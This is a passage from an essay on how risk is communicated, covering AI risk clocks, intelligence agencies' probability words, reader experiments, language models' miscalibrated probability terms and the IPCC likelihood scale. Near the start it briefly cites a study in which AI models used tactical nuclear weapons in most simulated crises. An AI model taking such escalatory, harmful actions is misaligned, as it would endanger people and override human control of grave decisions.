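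The AI Safety Clock's March 2026 move reduced many different developments to a single two-minute change. IMD (2026) lists dozens from the previous six months. Some are plainly relevant to uncontrolled AI, such as a study in which AI models used tactical nuclear weapons in 95% of simulated crises. Others have little to do with it, such as layoffs at the payments company Block. There was also good news, as the European Union had begun to enforce its AI law, with fines of up to 7% of a company's global revenue, and the US standards agency had started work on rules for AI agents. The team may have moved the hand two minutes for the bad news and ignored the good, or moved it six minutes forward for the bad news and four back for the good. The published reading would be the same either way, even though the two imply very different assessments of European regulation.

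A clock with three separate hands would avoid most of this problem, but it would be less striking. The problem is worse for the Doomsday Clock, because its board has to weigh nuclear weapons, climate change and AI against one another, and it doesn't publish separate readings either.

IMD has been more open than the Bulletin about what would move its clock next. It wrote in March 2026 that the next move would depend less on another powerful model than on whether AI crossed certain thresholds. These include the emergence of AI agents that run continuously across organizations with minimal human oversight, and of models that plan strategically over longer periods or coordinate with other AI systems. The descriptions are too loose to settle a bet, but because IMD published them in advance, readers can fairly question the setting if such agents become common and the hand stays at 18 minutes.

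### Eighteen minutes and eighty-five seconds

The AI Safety Clock's 18 minutes to midnight is almost 13 times as long as the Doomsday Clock's 85 seconds. This doesn't mean that AI is a fairly small part of the danger facing humanity, or that there is plenty of time to deal with it, though someone who saw both clocks on the news might conclude either.

Midnight on the Doomsday Clock is the destruction of civilization, while on the AI Safety Clock it is the point at which an uncontrolled AI *could* do significant harm, which might come years before any catastrophe or without one ever following. The Doomsday Clock also already covers AI, along with other threats. It started at seven minutes to midnight because of how that looked on a magazine cover, and the AI Safety Clock started at 29 for reasons IMD has described only in general terms. If IMD had started its clock at ten minutes on the same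 evidence and moved it by the same amounts since, it would now be past midnight.

The meaning of even a single reading depends on how much time the whole dial represents. The AI Safety Clock was first set at 29 minutes to midnight. If the scale is one hour, that is about halfway, since 31 of the 60 minutes have gone. On a twelve-hour clock face, 96% of the time has gone, and on a 24-hour clock, which IMD uses when it writes the time as 23:31, 98% has. Michael Wade, who directs the center behind the clock, explained the first setting by saying that the risk was going from medium to high, and that it was not too late to act. His explanation fits the one-hour reading best, and it is clearer than the clock.

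## Probability words in intelligence analysis

In March 1951, American intelligence agencies issued a National Intelligence Estimate, a joint judgment for senior officials, on whether the Soviet bloc was about to invade Yugoslavia. It concluded that an attack that year "should be considered a serious possibility." A few days later, the head of the State Department's Policy Planning Staff asked Sherman Kent, a former Yale historian on the board that produced the estimate, what odds the phrase meant. Kent said about 65 to 35 in favor of an attack. The official was surprised, because he and his staff had assumed much lower odds.

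In *Words of Estimative Probability*, Kent recalls that he then asked his fellow board members the same question. Their answers ranged from about 20% to 80%. They had gone over the text together and approved it without noticing that they disagreed. Even so, the agencies published an update in May, *NIE 29/1* (1951), which repeated that an attack was "a serious possibility". Any group of experts who sign a statement calling AI catastrophe a "serious risk" could likewise disagree about its likelihood without noticing.

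In early 1961, the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the heads of the American armed services, evaluated a CIA plan to land Cuban exiles in Cuba and bring down Fidel Castro. The State Department's *Foreign Relations of the United States, 1961–1963, Volume X, Cuba* reproduces their memo, in which they gave the plan "a fair chance of ultimate success", a phrase that went to the president. By later accounts, the officers who did the evaluation had put the chance at roughly 30%. "Fair" can mean mediocre or reasonably good, and someone who hoped to go ahead could easily choose the second meaning. The invasion, at the Bay of Pigs that April, failed within days.

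Writing "30%" instead of "fair chance" would have made the memo much harder to mistake for encouragement, but it would not have fixed everything wrong with it. According to the State Department's *Summary of Print Volume X*, the "fair chance" depended on the exiles getting significant local support within two days. The Joint Chiefs also warned that they knew about the exile force only at second and third hand, and they wanted officers to inspect it. They were evaluating a landing near Trinidad, which the planners later abandoned for the Bay of Pigs. President Kennedy needed to know all this as well as the odds.

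Kent worried about the opposite mistake. In a footnote, he says that a 30% chance of something important is highly significant, but an analyst who calls it "unlikely" will probably sound much more negative than she intends. An analyst can therefore honestly describe the same 30% as "a fair chance" or "unlikely", but the two phrases give readers opposite impressions of how likely the event is.

People agreed more on the meaning of common words than on phrases like "serious possibility". In an early CIA survey, both analysts and policy readers most often put "unlikely" at 20%, and about 80% of each group gave a figure close to that. "Probably" meant 75% to analysts and 70% to policy readers. Respondents agreed less about time frames. "The next few years" meant two to three years to 19% of them, two to four to 30%, and two to five to 34%. Readers will probably disagree in the same way about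 a warning of an AI catastrophe "in the next few years".

### The American and British scales

After the Yugoslav estimate, Kent and his colleague Max Foster tried to give the words fixed meanings. They first chose 11 phrases and attached odds to each, but decided that the evidence could never support such fine distinctions. Then they started from the numbers and kept only five levels. "Almost certain" meant 93% (±6 points), "probable" 75% (±12), "chances about even" 50% (±10), "probably not" 30% (±10) and "almost certainly not" 7% (±5). A few people pinned a chart of these levels to their office walls, and many laughed at it. Kent gave up on printing it in every estimate.

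An official American standard came decades later, after a much more serious failure. The badly flawed October 2002 estimate on Iraq's weapons used terms for confidence without explaining them, according to a National Intelligence University paper. In 2004, Congress required reviews of how well intelligence reports express uncertainty, and in 2007 a directive called ICD 203 turned that requirement into rules for analysts. The current rules are in *Analytic Standards* (2015), a revision of ICD 203 by the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI), which oversees the American agencies. Analysts who want to express likelihood must choose from two sets of terms that share seven likelihood bands, the numerical ranges that an official scale assigns to probability words. The British equivalent, the Probability Yardstick, is in the UK government's *Explaining Uncertainty in UK Intelligence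 Assessment* (2025).

| US band | US terms | UK band | UK term |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–5% | almost no chance; remote | above 0 to about 5% | remote chance |
| 5–20% | very unlikely; highly improbable | about 10–20% | highly unlikely |
| 20–45% | unlikely; improbable | about 25–35% | unlikely |
| 45–55% | roughly even chance; roughly even odds | about 40% to just under 50% | realistic possibility |
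| 55–80% | likely; probable | about 55–75% | likely or probable |
| 80–95% | very likely; highly probable | about 80–90% | highly likely |
| 95–99% | almost certain; nearly certain | about 95% to just under 100% | almost certain |

Neighbouring American bands share an endpoint, so an analyst who thinks the chance is exactly 20% can write either "very unlikely" or "unlikely". The British bands have gaps between them. The guidance doesn't explain the gaps, but they make sense if analysts round to the nearest 5%. Every multiple of five from 5% to 95% then falls in exactly one band, except 50%, which has no term. A British analyst who thinks the odds are even has to choose a term for a higher or lower probability, while an American can write "roughly even chance".

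The two scales disagree most just below 50%. A 42% chance of a coup is "unlikely" on the American scale and a "realistic possibility" on the British one. Readers could take the first phrase as a reason to stop worrying and the second as a reason to prepare. The scales also differ in smaller ways. For example, a 92% chance is "very likely" on the American scale but falls between two terms on the British one.

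The American and British scales are not much help with the low probabilities that matter most for AI catastrophe. The American scale starts at 1%, so it has no term for 0.38%, the median superforecaster's estimate of the chance that AI causes human extinction by 2100. The British scale would call this a "remote chance", but that term covers everything from 5% down to one in a billion. A concerned expert who thinks the chance of an existential catastrophe is 25% would have to call it "unlikely" on both scales, which is correct by definition, but few people would guess from it that the expert was alarmed.

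It is also unclear how often analysts use the American scale. In The Cipher Brief's *Intelligence Reform Should Include an Updated Probability Yardstick*, a former American analyst who wrote and edited thousands of assessments says that only a tiny percentage of them used it. The analyst proposes four bands instead of seven, arguing that nobody can forecast human behavior to within five percentage points. But five of the seven bands are at least ten points wide, so the scale rarely requires such precision. The analyst's complaint about wasted time is more convincing. The analyst sat through several debates about whether something was "likely" or "very likely" and doubts that the answer would have mattered to the reader.

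### Confidence in place of likelihood

ODNI bars analysts from putting a confidence level and a degree of likelihood in the same sentence, because readers confuse the two. An analyst who gives a confidence level without a likelihood follows this rule but can still confuse readers.

In January 2017, the CIA, the FBI and the National Security Agency (NSA) published their assessment of Russian interference in the previous year's presidential election. They judged that Vladimir Putin and his government had wanted to help Donald Trump's chances by discrediting Hillary Clinton. The CIA and FBI had high confidence in this judgment, and the NSA had moderate confidence. The agencies explained in an annex that high confidence generally reflects good information from several sources, and that such a judgment may still be wrong.

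The agencies did not say how likely the judgment was to be true. They gave only a confidence level, so many readers would have taken "high confidence" to mean something like "almost certain". The disagreement between the agencies was also hard to interpret, because it could have been about the sources alone or about how likely the judgment was. All three may have thought there was a 90% chance that Putin wanted to help Trump, with the NSA less impressed by the sources. Or the CIA might have said 95% and the NSA 60%.

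The agencies could have avoided this by stating in one sentence that Putin "very likely" wanted to help Trump, if that was their view, and giving each agency's confidence and the reasons for it in another.

Verbs cause a similar problem. Kent listed "we believe" and "we estimate" as synonyms for "probable", which was about 75% on his chart. But analysts also wrote "we believe it likely", and counting both "believe" and "likely" as 75% would give $0.75 \times 0.75$, or about 56%. Kent thought this ridiculous and preferred to ignore the verb whenever a probability word followed it. The modern scale gives no odds for such verbs, so "we assess" on its own could mean anything from a hunch to near-certainty.

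British analysts rate their confidence as high, moderate or low, based on their information, how rigorously they have examined it, and how complex and volatile the subject is. They add a short statement about where the remaining uncertainty comes from and, where appropriate, how they could reduce it. This is close to what Friedman and Zeckhauser recommend, because it helps a minister decide whether to wait for more evidence.

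### Printing the numbers next to the words

An official scale only works if readers know what its terms mean. In *Verbal probabilities*, Wintle, Fraser and colleagues (2019) tested four ways of telling them. The researchers recruited 924 members of the public, about half of them Australian, and showed each person eight statements from real American intelligence reports. One was that the situation in Afghanistan "will very likely continue to deteriorate". Each of the terms "very unlikely", "unlikely", "likely" and "very likely" appeared in two statements. For every statement, people gave their lowest, highest and best estimates of the probability the report's writers had in mind.

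Wintle and colleagues randomly divided the participants into four groups. One saw only the words. A second could click on a link to the ICD 203 table, and a third could see the range for a term by moving the mouse over it. The fourth read the statements in a dual format, meaning a probability word printed together with its number or range, as in "very unlikely (05–20%)". The main measure was how far a person's range, from $L_1$ to $U_1$, overlapped with the official band, from $L_2$ to $U_2$:

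$$\text{overlap} = \frac{\min(U_1, U_2) - \max(L_1, L_2)}{\max(U_1, U_2) - \min(L_1, L_2)}$$

The official range for "very unlikely" is 5–20%. A reader who thinks it means 1–15% scores 53%, because the two ranges share 10 of the 19 percentage points they cover together. A narrow answer scores low even when it lies entirely within the official range. For example, a reader who takes "likely" to mean 60–70% scores only 40%. It is fairer to also count how often readers' best estimates fell inside the official range.

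Mandel and Irwin (2021), in *Facilitating sender-receiver agreement in communicated probabilities*, added a group that saw only numbers. They analyzed answers from 1,202 people in the United States and Canada, who read a forecast about 1,000 displaced civilians in an invented humanitarian crisis. The forecast used NATO's scale, on which "unlikely" means 10–40% and "likely" means 60–90%. Some people read that it was "likely" that half of the civilians would survive, some read the same word with its range, and some read only the range. Others got "unlikely", its range or both. For half of the participants, the forecast was about civilians dying instead of surviving, which made no difference to the results. Mandel and Irwin measured overlap as the share of a reader's range that lay inside NATO's, so the overlap figures can be compared within each study but not between them.

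| Study | What readers saw in the sentence | Average overlap with the official band | Best estimates inside the band |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wintle and colleagues | Word only | 32% | 59% |
| Wintle and colleagues | Word, with the table one click away | 39% | 64% |
| Wintle and colleagues | Word, with the range on mouse-over | 40% | 65% |
| Wintle and colleagues | Word and range | 66% | 82% |
| Mandel and Irwin | Word only | 40% | 40% |
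| Mandel and Irwin | Word and range | 72% | 69% |
| Mandel and Irwin | Range only | 75% | 69% |

Printing the range in the sentence brought readers closest to the intended meaning in both experiments, by 34 points of overlap in the first and by 32 to 35 in the second. Mandel and Irwin found no significant difference between giving the word with the range and giving the range alone.

Putting the ranges in a separate table helped little, largely because people didn't look at it. In Wintle and colleagues' study, only 47% of those who could click through to the table ever did so, and on average they checked it for two of the eight statements. But this doesn't fully explain the result. Mandel and Irwin showed NATO's table to everyone in the groups above before the forecast, and let them look at it again before answering. In the word-only group, even people who took a second look did worse than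 those given the range in the sentence.

In Mandel and Irwin's study, many people who saw only words seem to have given up on finding a number. The median answer in the words-only group was about 50% for both "likely" and "unlikely". Some 23% of the group answered exactly 50%, compared with 5.5% of those who saw the word and range and 2.6% of those who saw only the range. This may be partly because the forecast concerned the survival or death of *half* the civilians, and readers looking for a number might have used that one. When Mandel and Irwin excluded everyone who answered about 50%, the differences between the formats shrank but did not disappear.

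These tests were easy for the formats that performed best, because the researchers asked people what probability the author had in mind, and some of them had just read a sentence that stated it. Almost a third of those readers in the second study still gave a best estimate outside the printed range, which is a little worrying. Neither experiment tested whether readers went on to make better decisions.

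Words for low probabilities were the least reliable. In Wintle and colleagues' experiment, best estimates for "unlikely" and "very unlikely" had a standard deviation of about 21 points, against 13 for "likely" and "very likely". They suggest that "unlikely" may draw attention to the event not happening without naming that outcome, or that people may get less practice with unlikely events because they notice events that happen more than events that don't. This is a problem for anyone who describes the risk of AI catastrophe in words, since most estimates of it are below 50%.

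People can also take the direction of a phrase as advice. Wintle and colleagues describe an earlier experiment in which almost three times as many people endorsed a medical treatment when told there was "some possibility" it would help as when told its effectiveness was "quite uncertain". A separate group had assigned the same probabilities to both phrases. The Joint Chiefs' "fair chance" may have influenced Kennedy in much the same way.

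### Why analysts prefer words

Analysts have known about these problems since Kent's time, and some have tried numbers. According to a CIA history, the Defense Intelligence Agency began an experiment with percentages in two of its main product lines in January 1976. Most analysts still express probabilities in words. Mandel and Irwin cite a study of tweets from the US National Weather Service in which 99.9% of the probabilistic forecasts were also in words, even though the organization has plenty of data.

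The UK government says its analysts avoid figures like 55% because most of their judgments don't come from quantitative data, and readers might think them more precise than they are. This is a good argument against single figures, but the yardstick defines "likely" as 55–75%, so giving that range would be exactly as precise as using the word. Defenders of words could reply that any number looks scientific, however wide the range. Alan Barnes heard this objection from his analysts when he introduced numbers in his Canadian intelligence unit, in a trial that ran from 2004 to 2011. They feared that readers would assume someone had calculated the figures, and they disliked percentages most.

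Barnes settled on a scale from 0/10 to 10/10 and printed the numbers next to the words, as in "very unlikely (1/10)". According to his account, as summarized by Wintle and colleagues, the analysts got used to the numbers, people paid more attention to the judgments, and the uncertainty in them became easier to see. Barnes had championed the idea and there was no comparison group, but his account does suggest that the resistance was partly habit.

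Mandel and Irwin collect several other explanations from earlier research. One is that words take less effort to produce, which is true and probably explains a lot. Another is that some analysts believe their readers can't cope with numbers. But studies have repeatedly found that people prefer to give probabilities in words and receive them as numbers, and the readers in both experiments understood the forecasts better when they had numbers.

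Kent called his opponents "poets", somewhat unkindly, and himself and his allies "mathematicians". The poets thought that no approved term could replace the flavor of a phrase like "may well", and that a writer on human affairs could hope to convey only a general sense. They also pointed out that many readers are poets too, and will miss a precise meaning however carefully the author has chosen it. Kent admitted this, but added, "I am not reconciled; I deplore it." The word-only results above support the poets' claim about readers but not their remedy, since the same kinds of readers did much better when shown the number.

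Vague wording also protects analysts after an error. Kent thought that analysts, consciously or not, look for an expression that seems definite but "absolves us completely of the responsibility", and he gave "serious possibility" as an example. Yugoslavia was not invaded in 1951. If the board had put the chance at 65%, critics would probably have called the estimate a failure, but because it wrote "serious possibility", nobody could say that it had been wrong. Analysts' fear of unfair blame is reasonable, because a manager can learn very little about an analyst from one miss. But an agency that allows vague phrases for this reason can't tell which of its analysts forecast well, even after a hundred forecasts.

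Official scales have already removed most of the protection that vague words give analysts. Under ODNI rules, "unlikely" means a 20–45% chance, so anyone can check a series of such judgments against what happened. ODNI also tells analysts not to avoid difficult judgments merely to reduce the risk of being wrong. Words outside the scales, such as "could" and "might", still offer protection. The British guidance discourages using "might" to hint at a judgment without stating it.

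The best argument for words, at least for AI, may be that some probabilities can't be estimated at all. Kent accepted this, though he sided with the mathematicians. He wanted to reserve "possible" for important events that were neither certain nor impossible and for which analysts had no basis for giving odds. He didn't want the word modified, so "serious possibility" broke his rule. Analysts who said they couldn't estimate a probability could expect readers to ask, "what are you paid for, anyway?" Someone who thinks that nobody can put odds on an AI catastrophe could follow Kent and call it "possible", without adding "remotely" or "very". Under his rule, that would mean that governments should consider some contingency planning, but it would not indicate whether the chance was 0.1% or 50%.

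### Language models and probability words

Many people now read reports through summaries by language models, the AI systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. A model can also change the meaning if it turns "5%" into "unlikely", or "unlikely" into "30%".

In *How Unlikely Is "Unlikely"?*, Petridis, Pelechrinis and Obradovic (2026) asked 19 models to put a number on 11 probability words, ten times for each word, and compared the answers with averages from 20 older studies of people. The models ranked the words in the same order as people did and gave similar numbers for "impossible", "even chance" and "certain". For the words in between, the models gave higher numbers. The largest difference was for "possible", at about 51% for the models and 37% for people. The models also varied most on "possible", and people have long disagreed about whether it means close to zero or close to 50%.

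If a model uses "unlikely" for a higher probability than its readers do, they will take the risk to be lower than the model's estimate. *We studied chatbots and language and saw a huge problem* (Kejriwal, 2026) gives a similar example for "likely", which a model might use for 80% while a reader takes it to mean 65%. An early version of the study that Kejriwal describes, *An Evaluation of Estimative Uncertainty in Large Language Models* (Tang, Shen and Kejriwal, 2024), tested much older models, including GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. The estimates shifted when the researchers wrote their prompts in Chinese instead of English.

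The opposite error is also possible. *Consistent but Miscalibrated* gave nine models sets of numerical risk estimates, for floods, cancer and other events, and had them choose from seven likelihood terms. All nine tended to choose words that were too strong, judged by the ranges experts have assigned to those terms. GPT-5.4 leaned that way by only about one percentage point on average, but most of the others missed by 24 to 41 points in one direction or the other. Most of those were small models, so the problem is less of a concern for people using leading chatbots than for people running cheap ones on a laptop.

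Petridis and colleagues found a similar divide when they gave each model a probability, asked for a word that described it, and then asked the same model in a separate query what number the word stood for. The average error was 4.5 points for GPT-5.5 and more than 26 points for four other models, including the small Llama 3 8B. Those four would have done better by answering 50% every time. An error of 4.5 points makes little difference to a 60% forecast, but it could turn a 1% chance of extinction from AI into more than 5%, unless models are more accurate near the ends of the scale.

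The nine models in *Consistent but Miscalibrated* were worse at expressing confidence than likelihood. They had to describe how uncertain each estimate was, using terms from "completely certain" to "completely uncertain". GPT-5.4 scored 0.96 out of 1 for matching likelihood words to the numbers, but only 0.37 for matching uncertainty words to the spread of the estimates. A different way of measuring the spread raised the second score to 0.57, which was still the best of the nine. The models mostly chose moderate terms such as "somewhat certain", whatever the numbers were. A reader who asks a model to summarise two risk reports, one well supported and one close to guesswork, may therefore see both described as equally certain.

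## The IPCC's likelihood scale and how readers understand it

The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that assesses research on climate change, writes for 195 governments, and newspapers report its conclusions to the public. This is a wider audience than that of intelligence analysts, who write mainly for officials who can ask them what a word means. According to the IPCC's *Background material* (2026), a briefing for a workshop on its methods, scientists draft a report over three to four years, outside experts and governments comment on it, and government representatives approve the summary line by line. The word "likely" in an IPCC summary has therefore had far more scrutiny than the Joint Chiefs' "fair chance". Psychologists have tested thousands of people to find out whether they understand the word.

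### From evidence to a likelihood

The IPCC's rules for wording come from a 2010 meeting of its scientists. In *Guidance Note for Lead Authors of the IPCC Fifth Assessment Report*, Mastrandrea, Field and colleagues (2010) tell author teams to start with the evidence for a finding. A team rates the evidence as limited, medium or robust, based on its type, amount, quality and consistency, and rates agreement as low, medium or high.

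The team uses these two ratings to decide its confidence in the finding, on a five-step scale from very low to very high. There is no formula for this, so two teams could give different confidence levels to findings with the same ratings, but confidence should generally rise with evidence and agreement. If the evidence is limited and agreement is low, the team reports only those two ratings.

Only then does the team consider whether it can state a probability. What it may report depends on how much it knows:

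| What the authors know | What they report |
|---|---|
| The processes are poorly known, or the thing itself is ambiguous | Evidence and agreement only |
| The direction of a change, but not its size | Confidence, where possible |
| The rough size, to an order of magnitude | Confidence, where possible |
| A range | A likelihood for the range, where possible; otherwise confidence |
| The probability of an event | A likelihood, with high or very high confidence |
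| A full probability distribution | The distribution or its percentiles, with high or very high confidence |

IPCC authors should give a likelihood for an event only when they have at least high confidence in it, so they don't have to state the confidence level next to it. If they follow this rule, a reader who sees "very likely" on its own can assume that they thought the basis for it was good. Readers can't assume this under the American intelligence directive ICD 203, because an analyst can judge something "very likely" with low confidence.

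Authors must also include in the chapter a "traceable account" of how they weighed the evidence and what they assumed. Mastrandrea and colleagues warn that groups tend to converge on a view and become overconfident in it, and suggest that each author write down a private assessment before the discussion starts. If Sherman Kent's board had done this in 1951, its members would have discovered before publication that they disagreed about what "serious possibility" meant.

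Janzwood's *Confident, likely, or both?* reports criticism that IPCC authors applied the rules inconsistently in the fifth assessment, and that the differences between the three scales (evidence and agreement, confidence, and likelihood) remain unclear. The IPCC is now working on its seventh assessment, and the February 2026 briefing still cites the 2010 note. The workshop aimed partly to recommend how systematic reviews could strengthen authors' assessments of uncertainty, so the practice may change.

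### Bands inside bands

The likelihood scale has seven main terms. Authors can also use three extra ones from an earlier assessment.

| Term | Probability |
|---|---|
| Virtually certain | 99–100% |
| Extremely likely (extra) | 95–100% |
| Very likely | 90–100% |
| Likely | 66–100% |
| More likely than not (extra) | above 50% |
| About as likely as not | 33–66% |
| Unlikely | 0–33% |
| Very unlikely | 0–10% |
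| Extremely unlikely (extra) | 0–5% |
| Exceptionally unlikely | 0–1% |

Most of the IPCC's bands are nested, whereas the American and British intelligence bands do not overlap. "Unlikely" (0–33%) contains "very unlikely" (0–10%), "extremely unlikely" (0–5%) and "exceptionally unlikely" (0–1%). An author can therefore correctly use any of these four terms for an event with a 0.5% chance.

Nesting has a scientific advantage because it lets authors state exactly what they know. If the evidence shows only that a probability is below a third, they can write "unlikely". An American analyst who uses that word also has to commit to a chance of at least 20%. But readers expect people to use the strongest word they can. A reader who sees "unlikely" may reasonably think that the authors would have written "very unlikely" if the chance could be below 10%, and so conclude that it lies between 10% and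 33%.

On this scale, the superforecasters' 0.38% estimate for human extinction from AI is both "exceptionally unlikely" and "unlikely". The concerned experts' 25% estimate for an existential catastrophe is also "unlikely", though it is about 66 times as large.

Mastrandrea and colleagues prefer that authors with enough information give a probability range, such as 90–95%, instead of a likelihood term. They also forbid using "about as likely as not" to express ignorance. Under this rule, someone who gives a bent coin a 50% chance of landing heads because she has never seen it tossed would have to say instead that she doesn't know.

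### What readers make of the words

Budescu, Broomell and Por recruited 223 volunteers from the University of Illinois community, 60% of them students, for *Improving Communication of Uncertainty in the Reports of the Intergovernmental Panel* (2009). Each volunteer read 13 sentences from the IPCC's 2007 report, including a forecast that heat waves and heavy rain would "very likely" keep becoming more common. They gave lowest, highest and best estimates of the intended probability, as the readers in Wintle and colleagues' experiment did.

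A control group saw only the sentences. A second group also saw the IPCC's table and could return to it by clicking a button. Two more groups saw a numerical range next to the term in every sentence. One of these groups saw the IPCC's own range, and the other saw a narrower range inside it. The table below pools the first two groups together and the last two together.

| Term | IPCC range | Median estimate, no range in the sentence | Median estimate, range in the sentence |
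|---|---|---|---|
| Very likely | above 90% | 86% | 90% |
| Likely | above 66% | 67% | 70% |
| Unlikely | below 33% | 33% | 24% |
| Very unlikely | below 10% | 33% | 17% |

Without a printed range, participants' median estimate was the same for "unlikely" and "very unlikely". They understood "very likely" better, but a quarter of them still put it below 70%. The IPCC's table made only a small difference. Across the four terms, 14% of the ranges given by people who had the table fell entirely inside the official ones, compared with 6% in the control group. Printing the range in the sentence helped, but 41% of best estimates still fell outside the official range, down from 53%.

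Double negatives may have caused some of the misreading, but probably not most of it. To get enough examples of the negative terms, Budescu and colleagues rewrote four sentences, and some became hard to follow, such as "It is unlikely that there has not been significant anthropogenic warming". A reader who loses track of the negatives could easily answer 80% instead of 20%. But the researchers found no systematic differences between sentences with the same term, and only one of the three "very unlikely" sentences had been rewritten.

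Another part of the pull toward the middle is almost unavoidable. If a term means 0–10%, nearly every mistake must be too high, because nobody can answer below zero. Averages are affected most, since a few people who answer at the wrong end of the scale can shift them a long way. Mother Jones' *It Is “Very Likely” That Scientists Are Confusing Us About Global Warming* (2014) reports average estimates from Budescu's research of 62% for "very likely" and 41% for "very unlikely", both much closer to the middle than the medians above. A reader who hears that an AI catastrophe is "very unlikely" may therefore think it is more probable than the expert meant.

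Budescu and colleagues suggest that the vagueness of an event may also affect how people read a probability word. Their participants gave "likely" a higher value when it described "the most extreme hot nights, cold nights and cold days" than when it described a sea level rise of four meters. The first event is vaguer, although the researchers note that the events also differed in other ways. They advise authors to define events as precisely as possible and to use probability words only for events that are clear. "AI catastrophe" would need a much more precise definition to meet that standard.

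#### Beliefs about climate change

The Illinois volunteers provided patchy evidence that people who doubt climate change read the IPCC's claims as weaker. Those more concerned about the environment tended to give higher figures for "very likely", but there was no consistent pattern for the other terms. When Budescu, Por and Broomell repeated the experiment with a nationally representative American sample, in a study published in 2012, people's readings did vary with their ideology and their views on climate change. Readers can interpret a vague word to fit what they already believe. Printing the range in the sentence helped people whatever their views, which is encouraging for a subject as divisive as AI risk.

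#### Twenty-four countries

The largest test covered 25 samples in 24 countries and 17 languages. *Improving communication of uncertainty in the IPCC reports* (Budescu, 2016) reports almost 11,000 valid responses. Participants read eight IPCC sentences, with either the official table available or the numerical range printed beside each term. In every sample, people interpreted the statements as probabilities closer to 50% than the IPCC authors intended.

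Again, printing the range brought estimates closer to the official bands and helped readers tell the terms apart. It also made the terms' meanings more similar across languages. A translator has to find a Polish or Korean phrase as strong as "very likely", but "greater than 90%" needs hardly any translation. This is a strong reason to print numbers in any international report.

### Changing the bands to fit the readers

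The IPCC could adopt the meanings readers already give its terms instead of teaching them the official ones. Ho, Budescu and colleagues (2015), in *Improving the communication of uncertainty in climate science and intelligence analysis*, derived such meanings from the multi-country study's data. They used estimates from between 331 and 352 Americans for each term on its own, and set the boundary between neighboring terms at the probability where the higher term began to fit better than the lower one. The resulting ranges were 0–15% for "very unlikely", 15–40% for "unlikely", 40–75% for "likely" and 75–100% for "very likely".

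Ho and colleagues then checked these new bands against the answers of British and Australian participants. Only 27% of the British best estimates and 25% of the Australian ones fell inside the IPCC's bands, even though the participants had access to the table. The new bands contained 50% and 45%. Some of the gain must come from widening the extreme bands, as "very likely" grew from 10 percentage points to 25, but not all of it can, because the new "unlikely" band is narrower than the old one.

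The new bands would also make the words less useful to scientists. The IPCC called it "likely" in 2001 that humans were causing global warming, "very likely" in 2007 and "extremely likely" in 2013. Those terms meant above 66%, 90% and 95%, so readers with the table could see the case getting stronger. If "very likely" started at 75%, it would cover a claim with one chance in four of being wrong as well as one that is nearly certain. (In 2021 the IPCC dropped the likelihood term altogether and called human influence on warming "unequivocal". The guidance note allows this when the evidence is overwhelming.)

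About half of the estimates fell outside even the new bands, so redefining the words can't replace printing numbers. Budescu recommended doing both. He also wanted the IPCC to end the overlaps between bands and to let authors print a narrower range, such as "likely (65–75%)", when they have good enough evidence. The Illinois experiment supports the last idea. For "very likely", readers who saw narrower ranges gave ranges 11 points wide on average, compared with 23 for those who saw the standard range.

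### "Unlikely" and "a small probability"

All of the IPCC's words for low probabilities are negative. English also has positive phrases for low probabilities, such as "a small probability" or "a slight chance". "A small chance of rain" makes people think about rain, and "rain is unlikely" makes them think about a dry day, even if both describe a 20% chance.

Juanchich, Teigen and colleagues, in *Negative verbal probabilities undermine communication of climate science*, ran eight preregistered experiments with 4,150 participants. People who read a low probability expressed in a negative phrase, such as "unlikely", thought there was less scientific consensus behind the statement than people who read a positive phrase. Euronews (2025) reports the researchers' explanation that people use words like "unlikely" in everyday conversation to express disagreement or doubt about what someone has told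 them. When the IPCC calls a very large rise in sea level "unlikely", its authors may all agree that the chance is below a third, but a reader can easily think they disagree.

The choice of phrase may also affect decisions. Earlier experiments by members of the same team compared the IPCC's negative terms with positive ones. The two sets conveyed similar probabilities, but in a role-playing task, people who read the positive terms were less likely to skip a precaution that turned out to be needed. Participants trusted the positive terms more but considered the negative ones more useful for making a decision. People who take precautions more readily will presumably also take more unnecessary ones, so the positive terms are better only where a missed danger is worse than a false alarm, as many people would say it is with extinction.

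These results are compatible with Budescu's, because a reader can overestimate the probability that "very unlikely" stands for and still think that scientists are divided over whether the danger is real. If one expert says "AI is unlikely to kill everyone" and another says "there is a small probability that AI will kill everyone", the first statement sounds like a rebuttal and the second like a warning, even if both experts mean 5%. Mastrandrea and colleagues suggest giving both sides of a risk, such as the chances of dying and of surviving. "A 5% chance that AI kills everyone by 2100, and a 95% chance that it does not" is clumsy, but a writer who uses it is harder to accuse of spin.

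### Negotiators and policymakers

Most participants in these experiments were members of the public, whereas the IPCC writes for governments, and some of its authors think the difference matters. Verma, Howgego and Padma asked two IPCC authors about the multi-country study. Shreekant Gupta, who coordinated a chapter on risk and uncertainty, wanted the IPCC to consider the study carefully. N. H. Ravindranath, who helped draft a summary for policymakers, saw no reason to change, because policymakers from 195 countries had understood the terms and none had "raised any serious objection". The lack of objections is weak evidence of understanding, because nobody on Kent's board objected to "serious possibility" either, even though its members took the phrase to mean different things.

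Experiments on actual policymakers are rare. The economist Valentina Bosetti and her colleagues ran one with negotiators and other policymakers at the 2015 Paris climate conference. They asked participants how much they expected the world to warm by 2100, showed them a summary of climate models' forecasts, and asked again. The policymakers changed their minds only a little, and gave the forecasts less weight than their own earlier beliefs. For example, if a negotiator puts a 20% chance on warming above some level, learns that the models imply 60%, and moves to 32%, she has given the models a weight of 0.3 and her earlier belief a weight of 0.7.

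Bosetti and colleagues randomly varied the format of the summary. Policymakers moved closer to the forecasts when they saw the individual models' estimates as well as the overall range. European business students, who started with similar beliefs, moved further than the policymakers, and the format did not affect their response. Testing a message about AI risk on students may therefore be a poor guide to how ministers will respond to it.

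The experiment shows that a clear numerical forecast may not persuade negotiators. It tested numbers and graphics, so it doesn't show how they read "very unlikely". Negotiators who aren't persuaded may be stubborn, but they may also have good reasons to distrust the models, or know something about future emissions that the models leave out. Policymakers would have better reasons to stick to their own views on AI, where forecasts rest on much less evidence.

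### Outcomes of low likelihood and high impact

The closest parallel in climate science to an AI catastrophe is a disastrous outcome that is improbable or poorly understood, such as the rapid collapse of an ice sheet. Mastrandrea and colleagues point out that risk depends on consequences as well as probability, so improbable outcomes can matter a great deal if their effects are large, long-lasting, widespread or irreversible. They encourage authors to report on the tails of a distribution (its extreme and least probable values), with numbers where possible and in words otherwise.

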